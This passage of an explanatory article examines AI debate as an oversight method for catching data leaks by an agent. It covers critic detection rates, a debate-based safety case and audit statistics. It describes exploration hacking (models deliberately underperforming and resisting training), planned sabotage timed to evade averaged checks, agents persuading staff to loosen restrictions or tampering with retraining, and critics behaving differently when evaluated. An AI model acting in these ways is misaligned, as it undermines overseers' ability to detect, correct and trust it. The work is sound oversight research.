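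Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the defender was no better than no critic. The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Selecting from 50 solutions can find only tricks that the model already uses occasionally, whereas long training can develop new ones. A fixed critic could be good enough against the existing tricks but fail against the new ones. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

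Attempts to train prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol in which the critic gives probabilities, have gone badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built a version with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The claims concerned a long text, and a larger model decided the last sub-claim in place of a human. Guan and Hou updated the critic five times for every update to the defender, in line with the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

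Neither model learned much. The smallest critic's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the defender's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the original claim, and the critic answered close to 50% at every level, although it had access to the text. Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not automatically lead to strategies a model can learn.

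Guan and Hou's experiment shows only that very small models failed to learn this game within about 100 rounds of training. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list model size and computing power among the likely causes, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds. They did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments, which it is meant to do. A larger model that could split a claim sensibly might behave quite differently.

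### What 80% accuracy can hide

Most of these experiments report accuracy on questions with two possible answers. That accuracy is not a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because neither answer stands for a violation. If half the claims were false and the judge made both kinds of mistake equally often, the human judges' 57.6% would mean detecting 57.6% of violations and wrongly flagging 42.4% of compliant records. The judge's acceptance of a record would then multiply the odds of compliance by only 1.4. For GPT-5.2, the same assumptions give a factor of 5.6 before the debate and 9.4 after it.

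Real judges rarely divide their mistakes so evenly. Suppose the company tests two critics on 100 leaking logs and 100 clean ones, and each is right 80% of the time. The suspicious critic flags 95 of the leaking logs and 35 of the clean ones, while the cautious critic flags 65 leaking logs and 5 clean ones. The table shows how they would perform on 100,000 logs, 100 of which contain a leak.

| | Suspicious critic | Cautious critic |
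|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the balanced test | 80% | 80% |
| Leaking logs flagged | 95 | 65 |
| Clean logs flagged | 34,965 | 4,995 |
| Accuracy on all 100,000 logs | 65% | 95% |
| Factor by which silence raises the odds of compliance | 13 | 2.7 |

When the suspicious critic raises no flag, that is far better evidence of compliance, but this critic is much less accurate on the real logs, and the company would have to review seven times as many flags. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on those logs and find no leaks. The company therefore can't work out from a critic's 80% score on a balanced test how many leaks the critic would miss or how many reviewers the company would need.

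The test sets also contain far more errors than a company would expect in its logs. Working alone, even the strongest defender that Elasky and colleagues used failed to solve about 26% of the problems. If one log in 1,000 contains a leak, errors in that test were about 260 times as common as leaks in the logs. A judge that learns to expect frequent errors may become too suspicious in deployment, and a human judge who sees hundreds of clean logs in a row may stop looking for leaks.

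### How the tested debates differ from the proved ones

None of these experiments tests the doubly-efficient theorems directly. The defender gives a solution or a short argument instead of a full transcript, the critic replies in ordinary prose, and the judge weighs the whole exchange instead of checking one named step. Persuasive writing can therefore influence the verdict.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes free-form debates, in which the judge considers the entire argument in a single conversation with no tree of sub-claims. Researchers used this format because it should make debate less brittle, although it would also make some questions extremely resource-intensive or impossible to settle. The Anthropic team trained its judges extensively with a fixed group of debaters, while many other experiments used judges with no such practice.

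Even in the mathematics debates, finding a wrong step was not enough to decide the verdict, because the judge had to rule on the final answer and a solution can contain a mistake but still end with the right number. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who spots a flaw may then have to solve the problem independently, which removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. The company's rule fits the theorem better in this respect, because one confirmed leak refutes the compliance claim.

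The debaters also differ from those in the theorems. Most were ordinary models following a prompt, and many had to defend an answer that the researchers assigned. Kenton and colleagues (2024) point out that the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the debaters' results against slightly earlier and later versions of each other became fairly stable after about 40% of training. This suggests that they had stopped improving, but the critic quibbled about wording, so it had not learned the honest strategy.

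The experiments measure errors by using questions with known answers, but a company would most want a debate in cases where nobody has checked the whole record. Success on competition mathematics may not carry over to deciding whether a message discloses customer data, which the judge cannot check by exact calculation.

The company could test the named-step protocol more directly by planting a leak in some of its logs and having a defender label all 1,000 entries as clean. The critic would have to name one entry, and a person would check only that entry. The critic's detection rate under the theorem's rules would be the share of leaking logs in which it named the planted leak. None of the experiments described here measured that rate.

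## From error rates to a defensible assurance

The company could plant leaks in its logs and measure how often the critic names them, but no one can judge from a detection rate whether the agent is safe to use. To show that a system is safe in a particular setting, engineers write a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They want to rule out sabotage, such as faking results in a paper.

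The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and then staff reset the data centre. The argument rests on four claims. Debate training has brought the models close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can gain by changing its strategy. In any such state, the agent errs in at most a small share of cases. Further training during use keeps that share small, and a few errors can't do serious harm.

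### The premises and their support

| Premise | Theorem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The debate game rewards honesty | Yes, for arguments that do not hinge on single steps | Mixed results from experiments |
| Training has converged | Only for idealised learners | Stable play in one mathematics experiment |
| The models have not avoided better strategies | None | None that would rule it out |
| Human input is good | None | Trials on questions with known answers |
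| Continued training keeps errors rare | A limit on total losses, if the scoring is accurate | None in the sketch |
| A few errors cannot do serious harm | None | An analysis of possible attacks, which developers would have to supply |

The premise that the game rewards honesty has gained the most support since 2025. Buhl and colleagues already had prover-estimator debate in mind before its theorem appeared. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable with their protocol, because its honest strategy does not depend on the opponent's. Neither protocol handles highly sensitive arguments. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that this problem does not arise for real questions, and left that part of their evidence blank.

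They also assume that a full debate, with every argument expanded and every end point judged, would reach the truth. It could fail to do so if a debater's definitions shift. In the company's case, a defender might count order numbers as customer data in one part of its argument but not in another, and someone who judged only a single end point would not notice. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate has no such step.

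### Evidence that training reached the equilibrium

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau places this strategy between two extremes. One is full verification, a proof that a given model obeys a specification on every input, which he thinks looks hard. The other is testing alone, which can't cover every case in advance. The strategy is to prove that a model is safe if training has converged, then gather evidence that it has. However rigorous the proof, the resulting assurance can't be stronger than the evidence of convergence.

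Showing that training has settled down is fairly easy. Training settled down in the mathematics experiment of Kenton and colleagues, but by then the critic was quibbling. In another test, the team instructed the defender to give wrong answers, but the rewards overrode the instruction and accuracy rose to about its usual peak. When they also weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors and training did not correct this. Kenton and colleagues consider prompted misbehaviour a relatively mild test and leave misbehaviour acquired through training to future work.

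It is much harder to show that the models have not overlooked or avoided a better strategy. Buhl and colleagues treat deliberate avoidance, known as exploration hacking, as the main threat, though they call that "mostly a hunch", and they know of no robust way to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze the defender and keep training the critic. If the defender's reward then hardly falls, the defender probably was not holding back. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that the threat is possible. They built models that held back on selected tasks and resisted training meant to bring out the withheld ability, although monitors could detect these simple cases.

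UK AISI also posted the sketch on a forum, where one reader argued that a general solution to exploration hacking would be almost as hard as aligning the model. If a model has learned an arbitrary password, trial and error will not get the model to reveal it, so developers would need a model already disposed to share what it has learned. The reader also expected that more training would always improve the debaters somewhat, which would leave developers unsure when the debaters were good enough.

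The objection is strong for open-ended arguments but weaker for the company's log, where a critic that only has to name a wrong line has about 2,000 to choose from. On a training log with a planted leak and a lying defender, a program could score every choice and compare the best with the critic's. The company would then know exactly how much reward its critic was missing on those logs, but not whether the critic behaves the same way on live ones.

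### What learning theory adds

Theorists have studied whether debaters can learn to play well at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, measure progress by *regret*, the extra reward a player would have earned by using the best single strategy from the start. If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium. With *N* possible statements and *T* rounds, the average regret per round shrinks in proportion to

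√(ln *N* / *T*)

The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*, the number of possible statements. For 1,000-bit statements, ln *N* is about 693, so average regret falls to 0.01 after about seven million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Prover-estimator debate can require players to be within four millionths of a point of their best reward, which would take more than 40 trillion rounds by the same formula.

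The result also assumes that players can consult an optimisation oracle, a procedure that finds the best statement against everything the opponent has done so far, with some random noise added. A developer with such a procedure would already have solved most of the exploration problem. The guarantee covers the average of all rounds, whereas a company deploys one final model. A small experiment with GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions did suggest that noise helps. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters varied their wording at random and saw slightly distorted scores, but the improvement was barely statistically significant.

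*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) shows that learning can be faster when a few strategies beat all the others whatever the opponent does. Grammatical sentences probably beat gibberish in this way, but a claim such as "step 612 is wrong" is a good move only if it is true.

Both papers treat the debate as a fixed game and don't examine whether its outcome is correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't initially know what the judge will accept and see only the verdicts. In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question every round, and the defender can use either of two arguments. The judge always reaches the truth if the defender uses the good argument, but the critic's reply decides the verdict if the defender uses the bad one. A defender that starts at random has a one-in-four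 chance of combining the wrong answer with the bad argument. If the critic then agrees, the defender wins, has no reason to change, and repeats the mistake in every later round.

By worst-case losses, a standard measure, this agreeable critic is as good as any other, because a perfect defender would beat every critic in every round. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring the critic by regret instead, which ignores the rounds that no critic could have won. Under that score, the best critic always argues the opposite of the defender's answer, and the defender gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however long the game lasts. The company could apply the same idea by penalising the critic's silence only on training logs where some challenge would have succeeded.

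Scoring by regret does not always work. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, opposed debaters with the best possible worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest exploring cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters both have the goal of finding the truth, which a safety case would have to establish. These examples show that training can fail even when an honest winning strategy exists, but they do not show how often this happens.

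### Judges and continued training

Buhl and colleagues use a model that simulates human judges, so a developer would have to show both that people usually judge correctly and that the model predicts their answers well. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, leaving only systematic errors as a concern.

Lechner and colleagues' results make this less reassuring. In ordinary online learning, where a model is given the right answer after each guess, its error rate can fall to roughly the share of feedback that is wrong. Debaters receive only a verdict on one exchange, and a wrong verdict can cause more than one mistake. In one example, wrong verdicts in 1% of rounds lead to wrong answers in at least 1.5% of rounds on average, even if the debaters cooperate. For some harder learning problems, the number of mistakes per wrong verdict grows in proportion to a measure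 of the problem's difficulty.

The safety case assumes that training continues while the agent is in use. This requires debates about everything the agent does, a simulated judge to score them, and regular retraining. The deployment rule, under which users trust the defender unless the critic objects, has no judge and so produces no scores. A company that relied on that rule could not use this part of the safety case.

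### Why single errors must be tolerable

A setting is *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. Let *L* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining, *T* the number of decisions and *ε* the error rate that debate training achieves. The total loss, compared with a perfectly behaved agent, then grows no faster than

*L* · *k* · √*T* + *L* · *ε* · *T*

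The first term is the harm done while adapting to new conditions, and the second is the harm from errors that training never removes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the company's 100,000 runs goes wrong. The second term is then 100 times *L*. With a cap of 20 customer records per run, that is 2,000 records, but without a cap a single error could leak the whole database.

Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error and argue that serious sabotage would take many of them. For example, if an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least ten harmful actions is about one in nine million, but the chance of at least one is 63%. But an agent that planned its sabotage could keep the same average over 1,000 runs by behaving perfectly in 999 and making every action harmful in the last. The sketch therefore requires that runs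 be isolated, so that agents cannot coordinate, and includes a separate check of each final paper by repeated debates.

In a high-stakes setting, a few errors can by definition be disastrous, and retraining afterwards can't undo the harm. To be 95% sure of no undetected leak in 100,000 runs, the company would need a rate of undetected leaks below about one in two million runs. Showing this by sampling would take nearly six million clean audits.

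Buhl and colleagues hope to adapt the argument, for instance by holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes one. They conclude that even the low-stakes version is "not strong with current techniques". One of them, replying to a sceptical reader of the UK AISI post, called the low-stakes premise the weakest part, because an agent might persuade staff to relax the restrictions or tamper with its own retraining. The company's agent sends live emails, so it is much more exposed than a research agent in a sealed data centre.

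### Auditing the runs that raised no flag

The company can measure what its critic misses, even though it can't yet prove that the critic is honest. The most direct way is to pick unflagged logs at random and have people read them. If a share *p* of the unflagged logs contain violations, the chance that *n* random audits find none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Limiting the share to about 1%, as in the earlier examples, therefore takes 300 clean audits, and limiting it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

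In the earlier batch of 100,000 runs, the critic flagged 2,088 logs, 90 of them correctly, and left 97,912 unflagged. The table is based on the assumption that a program has removed the harmless entries, so an auditor needs half a day per log.

| Clean audits | Limit on the share of unflagged logs with a violation | Missed violations this allows | Lowest detection rate this allows | Auditors' working time |
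|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 979 | 8% | 8 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 98 | 48% | 7 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 68 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 99% | 680 years |

Three hundred clean audits are compatible with a critic that misses more than nine violations in ten. If the critic had missed only ten violations, 3,000 audits would find none of them about 73% of the time, and even then the company could not rule out a detection rate of 48%. An audit of 30,000 logs would probably find some of the ten, which would raise the limit above the one in the table. The last row requires more logs than the batch contains, so the company would have to combine several batches and assume that the agent had not changed between them.

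The audits must be unpredictable, so the company should draw the sample after the agent has finished. An agent that knew which logs people would read could behave well in those. Auditors also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for these mistakes in its guarantees with two rates that each application has to supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If auditors overlook one violation in five, 300 clean audits support a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%.

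### Planting violations and checking flags

Estimating the detection rate takes far less effort with planted violations than with random audits, because most of the logs in a random audit are clean. If the critic flags 270 of 300 planted leaks, its detection rate for leaks of that kind is probably between 86% and 93%. The company can also give the same logs to its reviewers without the critic's help. This would test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong, which Elasky and colleagues found necessary for debate to help.

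The critic's overall detection rate depends on the mix of leaks. Suppose it catches all of 100 plain uploads, 90 of 100 renamed files and 50 of 100 paraphrased complaints. Its average is 80%, but if nearly all real leaks are paraphrases, it would catch close to 50% of them.

Real violations may also be harder to catch than planted ones because they use methods that nobody at the company thought to plant. A planted entry may differ in style from the surrounding text, and a critic could learn to spot the difference. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so a critic might read test logs more carefully than live ones. The company can reduce these problems by mixing the planted logs with live work and paying an outside team for every leak that gets past the critic.

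The best test of the critic's detection rate is violations discovered by other means. If customer complaints and traffic records revealed 20 real leaks, and the critic had already flagged 14 of them, its detection rate would be roughly 70%. This estimate is probably too high because it leaves out leaks that both the critic and the other checks missed.

Statistical methods can turn such test results into a formal guarantee. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses *conformal* methods, which set a system's threshold from past examples, to oversee agents during deployment without a debate. The company could do something similar if its critic gave each log a suspicion score. With 199 planted leaks, it would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and flag every log at or above it, missing nine of the planted leaks. The chance of missing one new leak would then be at most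 10 in 200, or 5%. This guarantee doesn't depend on the critic's honesty, but it does require the new leak to come from the same source as the planted ones, and it fails if an agent picks its method to avoid detection.

People should also check every flag, which gives the company its false-alarm rate. They should read the log entry before the critic's explanation, which may be persuasive but wrong. Mixing in some unflagged entries helps keep reviewers from assuming that everything they see is suspicious.

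### Two assurance statements

Suppose the company has checked all 2,088 flags, audited 3,000 unflagged logs without finding a violation, and run the test with 300 planted leaks. Its evidence would support this statement:

> Our agent completed 100,000 runs. An AI critic flagged 2,088 of the logs, and reviewers confirmed violations in 90 of them. Reviewers also read 3,000 randomly chosen logs from the other 97,912 and found no violation. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged logs contain a violation that our reviewers would recognise. The critic flagged 270 of 300 leaks that we planted, but we do not know how well it detects other kinds. These figures cover only actions that appear in the logs.

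It would not support this one:

> AI debate has verified that our agent sent no customer data outside the company in any of the 97,912 runs that passed.

The same evidence is consistent with up to 98 missed violations in those runs, more than the reviewers confirmed. Calling the runs "verified" would also suggest that a theorem applies, although nobody has shown that the trained critic follows the honest strategy.

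For a single log of 1,000 steps, the company could say that the critic flagged nothing and that fewer than one in 1,000 such logs contain a recognisable violation. It could not say that no step in this log broke the rule. The one-in-1,000 figure also applies only to a log picked at random. If a customer complains that a stranger has their phone number, the log of the run that handled their account is no longer typical, and someone should read it.

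### Triage, deterrence and false confidence

There is still a strong case for using such a signal to decide which logs people review. Reviewing 2,088 random logs from the batch would find about two violations, while reviewing the 2,088 flagged logs finds 90. Even a critic with a detection rate of 30% would lead reviewers to 30 violations with about the same effort. Its failure to flag a log would be almost no evidence of compliance, but each hour of human review would still find many times more violations than random sampling.

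Deterrence depends on whether the offender has to repeat the offence. A staff member who used the agent to leak ten files, each with an independent 30% chance of detection, would have a 97% chance of being flagged at least once. Someone who needed to leak only one file would go undetected 70% of the time. Anyone who found a method that the critic always misses could repeat it indefinitely. A weak signal can therefore discourage a habit of small violations, but it is much less effective against a single large one, which is consistent with the safety case's restriction to low-stakes settings.

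The opposing view is that people will read more into the signal than it supports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for drifting away from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have tended to present one as a justification after development. Arcadia Alignment raises a related concern that debate training will make models more compelling faster than it makes them more accurate on questions that are hard to check.

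False confidence does harm when it leads a company to drop other protections. If the company replaced a check that stops half of all leaks with a critic that catches 30%, more leaks would get through, even though its reports might look more impressive. The company should therefore not treat logs as compliant just because the critic didn't flag them. It should still add the critic to its existing controls, and keep auditing unflagged logs at random. It should also publish the number of audits next to any compliance claim, so that readers can see how many violations could have been missed.
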